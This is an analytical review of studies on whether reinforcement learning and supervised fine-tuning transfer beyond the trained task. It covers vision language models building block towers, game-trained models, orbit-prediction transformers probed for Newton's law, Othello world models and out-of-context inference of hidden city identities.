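RL also selects its examples automatically. If the eight attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, each one's reward equals the average, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Training therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes this as the main reason RL transfers better in vision language models, though SFT could use the same selection. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) warns that most comparisons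 change the objective, the supervision and the optimisation procedure along with the source of the data, so they can't show which one matters.

The best evidence that RL contributes more than better data comes from tasks that combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained with RL on Countdown generalized to longer lists of numbers and to formulas with unfamiliar structures, although some structures remained difficult. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on chains of three operations had to solve chains of four. Accuracy was about 5 percent after SFT and 42.6 percent after additional RL on chains of three.

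But RL may need initial SFT here too. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts if the SFT data had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

All these tasks use arithmetic, mathematics or simple operations that the models could already perform to some extent. Problems that require a new approach are harder. *OMEGA* (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that the familiar method could not solve, and after RL their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

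## Vision language models taught to build towers by reinforcement learning

The models in the 2025 tower study learned from pictures labelled with the right answers and never moved a block. Children learn about blocks partly by playing with them: they try things, predict what will happen and are often wrong. Many psychologists, including Piaget, have argued that this teaches children rules they can use in new situations. In their 2026 study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked whether vision language models (VLMs) would also learn more general rules by acting, using reinforcement learning (RL) in place of play.

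Researchers compared vision language models that learned to build towers by trial and error, through reinforcement learning (RL), with models that learned from examples of the best move, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They expected the RL models to do better on new towers and new tasks, and they expected physical quantities, such as a tower's stability, to be easier to decode from the RL models' later layers. The results did not clearly support any of these predictions.

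### The four tasks

A physics simulator produced all the pictures from the same camera angle, with cubes of the same size. Each tower was perfectly straight except for one misplaced block, either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it.

| Task | Misplaced block | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | on top | yes or no |
| Centre the top block | on top | how far to move it sideways |
| Centre the floor block | on the floor | how far to move it sideways |
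| Lift the floor block | on the floor | how far to move it sideways and up |

All four tasks depend on the misplaced block's distance from the middle of the tower. Because the camera and the block size never changed, a model could learn a fixed conversion from distance in the picture to the number in its reply.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with about 8 billion weights, on each task. They trained each copy for 10,000 steps, with one picture per step, and then ran all four tests on it with new pictures.

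### Rewards and advantages

In the stability task, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1. In the tasks that moved a block, the reward depended on d, the distance between the block's new position and the best one:

- 20·exp(−d²) if the resulting tower was stable
- 2·exp(−d²) − 2 if it was not
- −5 if the reply was unreadable

The lifting task had extra penalties for putting the block below the floor or inside the tower.

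The RL method was Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a reply's advantage is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the mean reward for replies to the same picture.

| Distance from best position (d) | Tower | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stable | 20.0 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | stable | 19.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | unstable | −0.3 | −0.97 |
| 0.8 | unstable | −0.9 | −1.03 |

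The mean reward is 9.5 and the standard deviation is 10.1. Training raises the probability of the two stable placements by almost the same amount and lowers the probability of the two unstable ones.

Suppose the model has improved, and its four replies all give stable towers, at distances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rewards range only from 18.3 to 20, but their standard deviation is also small, so the advantages still range from −1.56 to 1.01. Being slightly off centre now gives a reply an even lower advantage than an unstable tower did before. GRPO therefore keeps training the model to measure distances more precisely long after its towers have become stable.

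The full method also limits how much each update can change the model. Let ρ be the new probability of a token (a word or part of one) divided by its old probability. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η)·A, where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − η and 1 + η. If η were 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good reply by more than 20 percent would not increase this quantity any further. The original version of GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, but Schulze Buschoff and colleagues omitted this penalty, as is now common.

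### Scores on trained and untrained tasks

Each cell in the table gives the RL model's score, then the SFT model's. The maximum is 1 for judging stability and 20 for the other tasks.

| Tested on | Trained to judge stability | Trained to centre the top block | Trained to centre the floor block | Trained to lift the floor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.60 | −0.26 / 0.51 |
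| Centre the top block | 10.63 / 12.17 | 20.00 / 20.00 | 0.04 / −0.06 | 0.75 / −0.21 |
| Centre the floor block | −0.37 / −0.37 | −0.15 / −0.26 | 20.00 / 20.00 | 5.40 / 19.32 |
| Lift the floor block | −0.72 / −0.76 | −0.54 / −0.58 | 3.74 / −5.00 | 17.31 / 19.86 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both came close to the maximum on the trained task, and reinforcement learning was never better there. On the other tasks, each method was sometimes ahead.

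The most striking failure to transfer was between the two centring tasks. Models that centred the top block almost perfectly scored below zero with a block on the floor, and training on the floor block did not help with the top one. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that the tasks are the same except that the floor block starts further away. The models may therefore have learned to convert distance to a number in a way that worked only within the range of distances in their training pictures.

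That would be a general failure to measure, which is not quite the same as a failure to understand towers. The floor task is also a strange test of physics. Under its prompt, the block is supposed to go on top of the tower but can only be moved sideways, which would leave it inside the tower's base. A model that had learned that solid objects can't overlap might not give the rewarded reply.

Transfer from centring the top block to judging stability was better, especially with RL. The paper's text gives 0.624 for both methods, but its results table and appendix give 0.788 for RL, so the text's RL figure is probably an error. The model was above chance at judging stability from the start and improved only slightly while it learned to centre blocks, so not all of the 0.788 is due to transfer.

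The scores of 10.63 and 12.17 in the other direction are also hard to interpret. Replying zero when a tower is already stable keeps it stable and earns points, so a model that hardly moved the block could get a middling score. The two models trained to judge stability both scored −0.373 on the floor block, as would be expected if both gave the same reply, such as zero, to every picture.

### Unreadable replies

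Some of the low scores come from replies in the wrong format. The SFT model trained to centre the floor block scored exactly −5, the penalty for an unreadable reply, on the task of lifting it. It presumably gave one number every time instead of two.

The RL model trained on lifting had the opposite problem, often giving two numbers when the task required one. Its score on centring the floor block rises from 5.396 to 12.772 if only readable replies count, which implies that about four in ten were unreadable. Even the higher score is well below the SFT model's 19.32.

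Format matters most for the same model's score of −0.26 on judging stability. Of its 10,000 replies, 5,770 were unreadable, but 74 percent of the readable ones were right. The SFT model trained on lifting gave readable replies but did no better than chance. The RL model may have learned something useful about stability from lifting blocks, or it may only have kept the original model's ability while SFT destroyed it. The pictures that got readable replies may also have been easier than average.

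Unfamiliar instructions are a less likely cause of failure here than in the card game. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried four other prompt wordings, and the fine-tuned models' scores changed little.

### Photographs of wooden towers

The models also judged the 100 photographs of real towers from the earlier study. Those trained to judge stability scored 60 percent after RL and 59 percent after SFT. The other RL models scored between 31 and 57 percent, and the other SFT models between 53 and 57 percent.

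All the models scored below the human average. But with only 100 photographs, chance moves a score by about 5 points either way, so 60 percent is weak evidence of transfer and also weak evidence that the best models were worse than people. The scores also don't show a clear difference between RL and SFT.

### Decodable but perhaps unused

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues checked whether the models had extracted the relevant information from 600 pictures of towers with a misplaced top block. They trained linear classifiers and regressions on the activity in each layer, using only activity from before the model processed the question.

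The top block's offset, like the tower's stability, was decodable throughout the original model, and neither RL nor SFT made much difference to this. So missing information can't explain the errors on these pictures.

This is weaker evidence of competence than it may seem, because a model can judge a tower's stability from a few pixels without understanding balance. The analysis also left out pictures with a block on the floor, which accounted for most of the failures.

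Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that the models learned task-specific shortcuts. This is plausible, but they did not find a specific cue the models relied on. They compared which parts of the picture the models attended to before and after training, but the results were too noisy to identify one. In these pictures, the top block's offset also determines whether the tower stands, so a model that judged stability by the offset would be using the right feature. It could still fail on another task if it had learned to connect the offset with only one kind of reply.

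Researchers can test whether a model uses a decodable quantity by changing that quantity inside the model and checking whether its answers change. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues did something like this with the direction of motion in video models. They had to alter dozens of dimensions of the models' activity together before the decoded direction changed. They take this as evidence that the models have no compact variables like those in a physics engine, although the models' representations are good enough to predict physical events. A similar experiment on the tower models could show whether the offset affects their replies.

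### Learning a second task faster

Some of what carried over may not show up in the test scores. Learning to centre the top block helped the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B learn to judge stability faster, even though it did not make the model good at that task. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested this by giving both the trained model and the original up to 100 steps of SFT on stability.

Models that had learned centring by SFT were above chance after 5 steps, while the original model took 25 steps to reach chance. Much of this early difference probably arose because the original model had not yet learned the required reply format. After 100 steps all its replies were readable, but it was still less accurate than the SFT models.

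The table gives accuracy in judging stability after those 100 steps, for models with different amounts of earlier training on centring.

| Steps of training on centring | After SFT on centring | After RL on centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| 4,000 | 84.4% | 69.5% |
| 6,000 | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| 8,000 | 80.6% | 65.9% |
| 10,000 | 80.0% | 58.8% |

The head start from SFT was largest at 4,000 steps and then shrank a little. The head start from RL shrank much more, perhaps because the model was becoming more specialised in centring. In the card game, transfer also peaked early in SFT and then declined. The comparison between SFT and RL may favour SFT, since the additional training on stability also used SFT.

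Some of the head start may come from familiarity with the pictures. Training another copy on a task that doesn't involve judging distance, such as naming the top block's colour, would show how much familiarity alone helps.

### Longer training, larger models and two tasks

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried several other ways to get the models to transfer, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they extended RL to 48,000 steps, the model lost its only successful transfer, from lifting the floor block to centring it.

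They also let the model reason at length before replying while it learned to centre the top block. Reasoning had made the largest difference in the card game, but here it did not help with the other tasks. This may be because arithmetic can be done step by step in words, while measuring a distance in a picture mostly can't. Neither using smaller adapters nor leaving the model's image-processing part unchanged helped.

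Using a larger model made little difference. Qwen3-VL-32B, which has about four times as many weights as the main model, learned to centre the top block through RL but showed no meaningful transfer, though it improved somewhat at judging stability after SFT. A second RL method, which adjusts the probability of whole replies instead of single tokens, also taught the task without meaningful transfer. Models from two other families, Llama and Gemma, showed no transfer after RL either.

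RL showed one benefit when the model learned two tasks in succession, first centring the floor block and then judging the stability of towers. After RL the model could still do both, although it often used the wrong format for centring, whereas after SFT it soon lost the ability to centre the block unless the training mixed the two tasks. However, the RL model could not centre the top block.

### How much interaction the models had

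The main experiment is a limited test of the idea from developmental psychology. The model is given one picture, produces one reply and receives a numerical reward. It is never shown a tower falling, so it can't learn which way the tower fell or what would have kept it up. A child playing with blocks can observe both and also chooses what to try next.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tried to address this with a version of the lifting task that used three pictures. The model saw the starting position, then two moves and the result of each, before making its own move. It learned this task well but could not do the version with one picture, and a model trained on one picture could not do the version with three.

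This still isn't much like play, because the model did not choose the first two moves. The new version also allowed a wider range of numbers and both upward and downward moves, so the changed reply format may partly explain the failures. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues acknowledge that interaction might help only when the model takes long sequences of its own actions.

Their other main reservations concern the training method. They trained only low-rank adapters and stored the original weights with 4 bits each to save memory, though earlier research found that this compression does little harm. They also suggest training on more varied tasks. Each model in the main experiment practised a single task, with one camera angle and one misplaced block, so little discouraged it from learning a rule that worked only on that task.

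### Transfer from physics puzzles

Studies with longer interactions or more varied tasks report more transfer. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the tower study. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of physics puzzles. In one, the model places a ball to set off a chain of collisions, and in the other it removes supports at the right moments. When the model fails, it can try again with a record of its earlier attempts. It was then tested, without further training, on pool and three other games.

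| Share of tasks solved | Pool, first attempt | Pool, within 15 attempts | Angry Birds | Cut the Rope | Kinetix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.3% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 26.5% | 20.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| After SFT | 2.0% | 67.0% | 41.2% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| After RL | 0.0% | 69.0% | 45.6% | 17.1% | 19.2% |

In pool, training reduced the model's success on the first attempt from 23.5 percent to zero but raised its success within 15 attempts to 69 percent. Random shots succeeded within 15 attempts 48 percent of the time, so much of the improvement could come from varying the shot after a failure, which requires little knowledge of how balls move. Xu and colleagues instead conclude that the model acquired physical intuition that transfers to new environments.

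Angry Birds is better evidence, because the success rate more than doubled and random play did badly. But judging by the percentages, there were only 34 levels, so each level changes the success rate by about 3 percentage points. In Kinetix, which requires precise control of motors and thrusters, the trained models did worse than random actions.

RL was only slightly ahead of SFT on the new games. The SFT examples were records of other models' attempts, usually with several failures before a success, so an SFT model could learn from their trial and error. The choice of training puzzles mattered more than the training method. A model trained with RL on the ball-placing puzzles alone scored 41.2 percent on Angry Birds, compared with 23.5 percent for the other set alone and 45.6 percent for both.

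### Transfer from video games

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model the long interaction that the tower study lacked. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on five levels of *Super Mario Land*, where it chose which buttons to press over more than 100 turns and saw the result each time. GRPO worked poorly over so many turns, so they used a method that adds a small network to estimate how well the game is going.

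The average distance covered in the five levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. Gains elsewhere were much smaller:

- 32.2 percent from other starting points in the same five levels
- 41.5 percent in five other levels
- 23.1 percent in a different game, *Super Mario Bros.*

If the model had simply learned to play well, it should have gained more from new starting points in familiar levels, although starting further along also leaves less distance to gain. A short stage of SFT before RL had included pictures from the five other levels, so they were not entirely new, and *Super Mario Bros.* is the cleaner test. Scores on three general tests of visual reasoning and knowledge changed by less than 2 points.

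Other studies do find that training on games improves general reasoning. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RL on the game Snake and tested it on questions about pictures.

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic about 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| SFT on Snake | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |
| RL on Snake | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |

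When Xie and colleagues rewarded randomly chosen moves instead of good ones, the average score hardly rose, so practice with the reply format can't explain the improvement. Training on a version of Snake described only in words produced about four fifths of the average gain. Most of what transferred was therefore probably a way of reasoning rather than a better understanding of pictures.

Training on a wider variety of games can also help. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-weight language model on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols. Its accuracy on a separate set of reasoning problems rose from 56.0 to 63.5 percent, only slightly above the 62.3 percent reached with RL on mathematics problems. The effects on competition mathematics and programming were inconclusive. *IPR-1* (2025) describes training on more than 1,000 games and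 reports that adding games improved performance, with some transfer to games outside the training set.

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) reports that RL on written questions generated from simulators improved language models' answers to real olympiad mechanics problems, although the training included no real problems. Pre-training data contains a lot of text about mechanics, so RL may have taught the models to apply laws they had already learned. The tower models also had to estimate the relevant distances from a picture and use them to choose moves.

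## A model that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

In the cases so far, researchers fine-tuned a model on a task and then checked how far the new skill carried over. Vafa and colleagues instead used fine-tuning to find out what a model had already learned. They trained the model to predict where planets go, then fine-tuned it on other quantities.

Orbits suit this test because one short law produces all of them. The model also receives coordinates, so it doesn't have to estimate distances from a picture as the tower models did. In the 17th century, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also covers cannonballs and tides. In MIT's article about the study, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says both men's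 models worked about equally well on the original task and that Newton's contribution was "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

### Predicting positions

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis into 7,000 bins, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. This pre-training covered only orbits, so it was narrower than a language model's.

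The model's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean they accounted for all the variation in the true values. Repeating a planet's last position would also give a high R², because a planet moves little in a week. But the model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's for the next step, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### Predicting forces

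Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

A model that predicted orbits by computing this force should need little further training to output it. Vafa and colleagues first tested this on the eight planets of our solar system. They fine-tuned the model on the true force at 1 percent of the observations, a few dozen labels, and had it predict the rest. Every force should point at the Sun and grow as the planet gets closer, but the predictions were poor.

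They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 single-planet systems to predict only the strength of the force. To find the rule behind its answers, they used symbolic regression, in which a program assembles formulas from simple operations and keeps the one that best matches the data. They ran it on five samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas, two of which are in the table.

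| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Model, second sample | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Model, fourth sample | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

The formula for the second sample doesn't include distance. Its value always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the force it predicts is almost the same everywhere.

The formulas are good evidence that the model's answers follow no simple law. They are weak evidence for the claim by Vafa and colleagues that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set, and symbolic regression can return almost any formula when no simple one fits.

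As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true state of each system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) to a much simpler learner, which predicted the force from the two labelled examples with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the labels and the formula search were good enough to find the law.

This control had an easier task than the transformer. The test points were those whose states most resembled labelled ones, which suits a method that copies its nearest neighbours. The control was also given each planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly have inferred, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Labelling two points in every test system gave the transformer some chance to make up for this. In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues pre-trained a model on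 pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong, although it does shrink with distance.

The test on our own solar system is better evidence, because it didn't require the model to know any masses. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet had length 1. The direction of the force depends only on the positions of the planet and the Sun, which the model had.

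They also tried three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' predictions of the force at the other positions were mostly poor. All three models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

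### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues use a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe, to check whether a model extrapolates from the state across many small artificial datasets.

Vafa explains the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog starts on the first pad and calls out each move as right (R), left (L) or stay. Anyone who hears the calls can work out which pad it is on. That pad is the state, and different sequences of calls can lead to the same state. R and RRL both end on pad 2, while RR ends on pad 3.

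Vafa and colleagues give every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 sequences of calls with the labels of their final pads. They then record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this 100 times, starting from the same pre-trained model but with new labels. Suppose the first four rounds gave these answers:

| Round | R (pad 2) | RRL (pad 2) | RR (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
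| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probe has two measures:

- **Respecting state (R-IB):** how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer. R and RRL agree in three of the four rounds, which gives 0.75. A model that kept track of the pad would score 1.
- **Distinguishing state (D-IB):** how often two inputs with different states get different answers. R and RR differ in two of the four rounds, which gives 0.5. That is what we would expect from a model that kept track of the pad, since two pads get the same random label half the time.

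A model that always answered 1 would score perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

With five pads, every type of network they pre-trained always predicted legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network that must store everything it remembers in a fixed-size memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, suggest a reason for such differences. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single state.

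For orbits, Vafa and colleagues used labels that were weighted sums of the numbers describing a system's state, and checked whether the model made similar predictions for systems with similar states. Often it did not, and it sometimes made similar predictions for systems with very different states.

The probe tests pre-training and fine-tuning together, so a low score could mean either that the model never represented the state or that fine-tuning on 100 examples damaged or failed to use a good representation, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of feature distortion. Vafa and colleagues studied how models adapt because people use pre-trained models as tools for new tasks. Someone fine-tuning a model would get the same disappointing result from either cause, though the two need different remedies.

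### Othello boards with the right legal moves

Othello is a more complicated test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves from 20 million games, without showing them a board. The next move that the transformer rated most likely was legal 99.9 percent of the time.

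On the probe, the transformer pre-trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing between boards. A transformer without pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pre-training had not improved either score.

To find out what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. The model had been trained to predict the next move, and it had retained enough information about the board to do that.

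The probe showed the same pattern. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.46 when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. All five types of network showed a gap in this direction, both on the boards and on the lily pads, where every pad except the first and last allows the same moves.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this to the training signal. Training the model to predict the next move directly rewards it for representing squares that affect which moves are legal. For the other squares, the measured direct reward was indistinguishable from zero. The model still gets an indirect signal to represent them, because later predictions can use what it computed earlier, and because the same weights process every turn, including turns when those squares do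 matter. Simple classifiers could therefore read these squares from the model's activity better than chance, but less accurately than the squares that mattered for the next move.

Whether such a model has learned the board depends partly on how we define a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) counts an internal representation as a world model if it is sufficient to reconstruct the state of the game. It cites earlier work in which researchers decoded the board from an Othello model's internal representation and changed the model's predictions by altering that representation. The model therefore uses at least part of what can be decoded. Vafa and colleagues also require the board to guide what the model learns next.

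Even an incomplete representation of the board was useful for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict which colour had more discs, accuracy was 95.6 percent with pre-training and 75.4 percent without. Pre-training also helped with two other questions about the board. A model can therefore score low on the probe and still transfer well to new tasks.

### Neighbouring positions as unrelated tokens

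*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why the orbit model did not learn Newton's law, starting with the 7,000 bins. Each bin has its own list of 768 numbers. These start out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the model has to learn from the data that they are close together.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict a bin's position from a linear combination of the published model's 768 numbers. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes. On the resulting map, a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a model with such a poor map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate the force either.

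That argument is hard to reconcile with the model's accurate forecasts, because the model must represent the planets' positions precisely somewhere in its calculations to make them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form. They also tested only the numbers attached to the bins, so later layers could hold a better map.

They studied how the map develops by training small transformers on waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the map's error was approximately

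1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33 / D^1.15

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. In larger tests with 7,000 bins, adding data eventually brought little improvement, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal. But bins that are too wide make the predictions imprecise.

The model can also take coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. When a model predicts an orbit step by step, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave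 better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

Predicting orbits more accurately was not enough for a model to learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues trained models that took different numbers of past positions as input, then looked for linear combinations of each model's internal activity that gave either the ellipse's dimensions and orientation or the force. The table gives approximate R² values for these fits.

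| Past positions visible | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

They conclude that the model with a long memory uses Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, while the model with a short memory uses Newton's, calculating the force and using it to find the next position.

We can see why two positions lead to a force. If x(t) is the planet's position, Δt a short time step and a the acceleration due to gravity, then

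x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. For example, in units where the star's gravitational parameter, GM, is 1, a planet circling at distance 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. In a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 to the left, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

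A model given only two positions must compute something equivalent to that 0.04 to predict accurately, so it is less surprising that the force was decodable.

### Explanation or refutation

Liu and colleagues explain part of the first result more than they refute it. Vafa told MIT that his group was asking only whether AI models had made the leap from predictions to an understanding of the world, whether they have "done it so far," and not whether they could. So a different model that did learn forces would not change the answer for the original one.

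Liu and colleagues showed that the force was decodable, but they did not repeat the original test. They did not fine-tune their models to report the force or run the inductive bias probe, so their models might still have done badly at both.

Their orbits were also simpler. GM was always 1, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the models could not learn that a heavier star pulls harder. In Vafa and colleagues' data, stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving, but finding out how strongly its star is pulling takes at least a third, so a memory of two positions would not have been enough for that data. Half of those systems also had six-month time steps, which are far too long for the formula above to work for a planet like the Earth.

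Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, stayed closer to the original study and did fine-tune on forces. Their transformer also had about 109 million weights and 7,000 bins, but they trained it on only 100,000 orbits. They tried several additions to the training:

- **Angular momentum:** the model also learned to report this quantity, which stays constant along an orbit.
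- **Relative coordinates:** the model predicted how the planet moved relative to its star.
- **Temporal objective:** the model also learned to predict how its internal representation of a body would change as the body moved.
- **Pairwise geometry:** an added component used distances and relative motion to propose each body's next move.

They then fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on other points along the same orbits. The cosine in the table measures how closely the predicted forces match the true forces in direction. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

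| Training | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative coordinates and temporal objective | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative coordinates and pairwise geometry | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The version with the most accurate forecasts had the worst force directions, so better forecasts did not reliably lead to better forces. Even the best cosine, 0.54, is what we would get if every force were about 57 degrees off.

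Some of these differences may be due to chance. The forecast errors are averages of three training runs, and one bad run accounts for most of the 1.08. The cosines come from one run of each version, and when Christou and colleagues compared the first two versions over five runs, both averaged 0.29. The fine-tuning orbits also had a star about 100 times as heavy as the heaviest in pre-training, so the planets moved at unfamiliar speeds.

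### Whether the restrictions build in the answer

Researchers can get a network to find the law of gravitation by building in enough physics. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues did this by building Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. Liu and colleagues assumed very little by comparison. They limited the model to recent positions, which doesn't require assuming anything about gravity or the square of the distance, and much of physics is local in this way.

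Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew what kind of equation governs orbits. Models with longer memories made better predictions, which they think is because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who did not know Newton's law and picked the model with the smallest error would have ended up with Kepler's ellipses.

Teoh and colleagues propose a less specific restriction. As well as predicting the next token, their model is trained to predict its own next internal state from its current state and that token. They prove that if it learns to do both perfectly, each state must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Christou and colleagues' temporal objective, which gave the best force directions, is related. However, this condition does not favour Newton over Kepler, because an ellipse, the orbital period and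 the planet's current position and direction of travel also contain everything needed to predict the rest of the orbit.

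## Cases where training did transfer

A few of the earlier experiments found some transfer. Models that learned to judge towers and pyramids together did better on photographs, and a small network trained on varied causal chains could handle branching graphs. Other researchers have found much wider effects, with fine-tuning on a narrow task changing a model's answers to questions that look nothing like the training data. These results are the strongest evidence against general pessimism about fine-tuning, although much of what transferred often came from pre-training.

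### A city identified from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving the distance or direction between the renamed city and a known one. In one example, the distance between City 50337 and Sydney was 16,900 km.

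A single example, such as the distance from Sydney, only places the city somewhere on a circle. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not copy the location of a nearby one. Treutlein and colleagues also added small errors to the distances so that they would not match figures the model might have memorised in pre-training.

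When asked which city "City 50337" was, the fine-tuned models named it correctly 56 percent of the time on average. They also assigned a 57 percent probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data contained only distances and directions, so the models had inferred a hidden fact and could use it to answer new kinds of question, which the tower models could not do.

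The models did worse on a question much closer to their training. Their estimates of the distances to far-off cities were off by 283 km on average, but the errors were larger for cities less than 2,000 km away. Treutlein and colleagues think the models had trouble giving distances outside the range they had trained on. The models that learned to centre blocks may have failed on the floor block for the same reason.

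In another task, GPT-3.5 trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, which also had meaningless names. For example, one function gives 6 for the input 19. The models could then define most of the simpler functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down", without having trained on any definitions. They could also define functions with large constants, such as x + 883, which are probably rare in pre-training data.

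A third task used single coin flips. Some models trained on a coin that landed heads 70 percent of the time, and others on one that landed heads 80 percent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models did not state the probabilities very accurately. But Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it assigned to the 80 percent answer. This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

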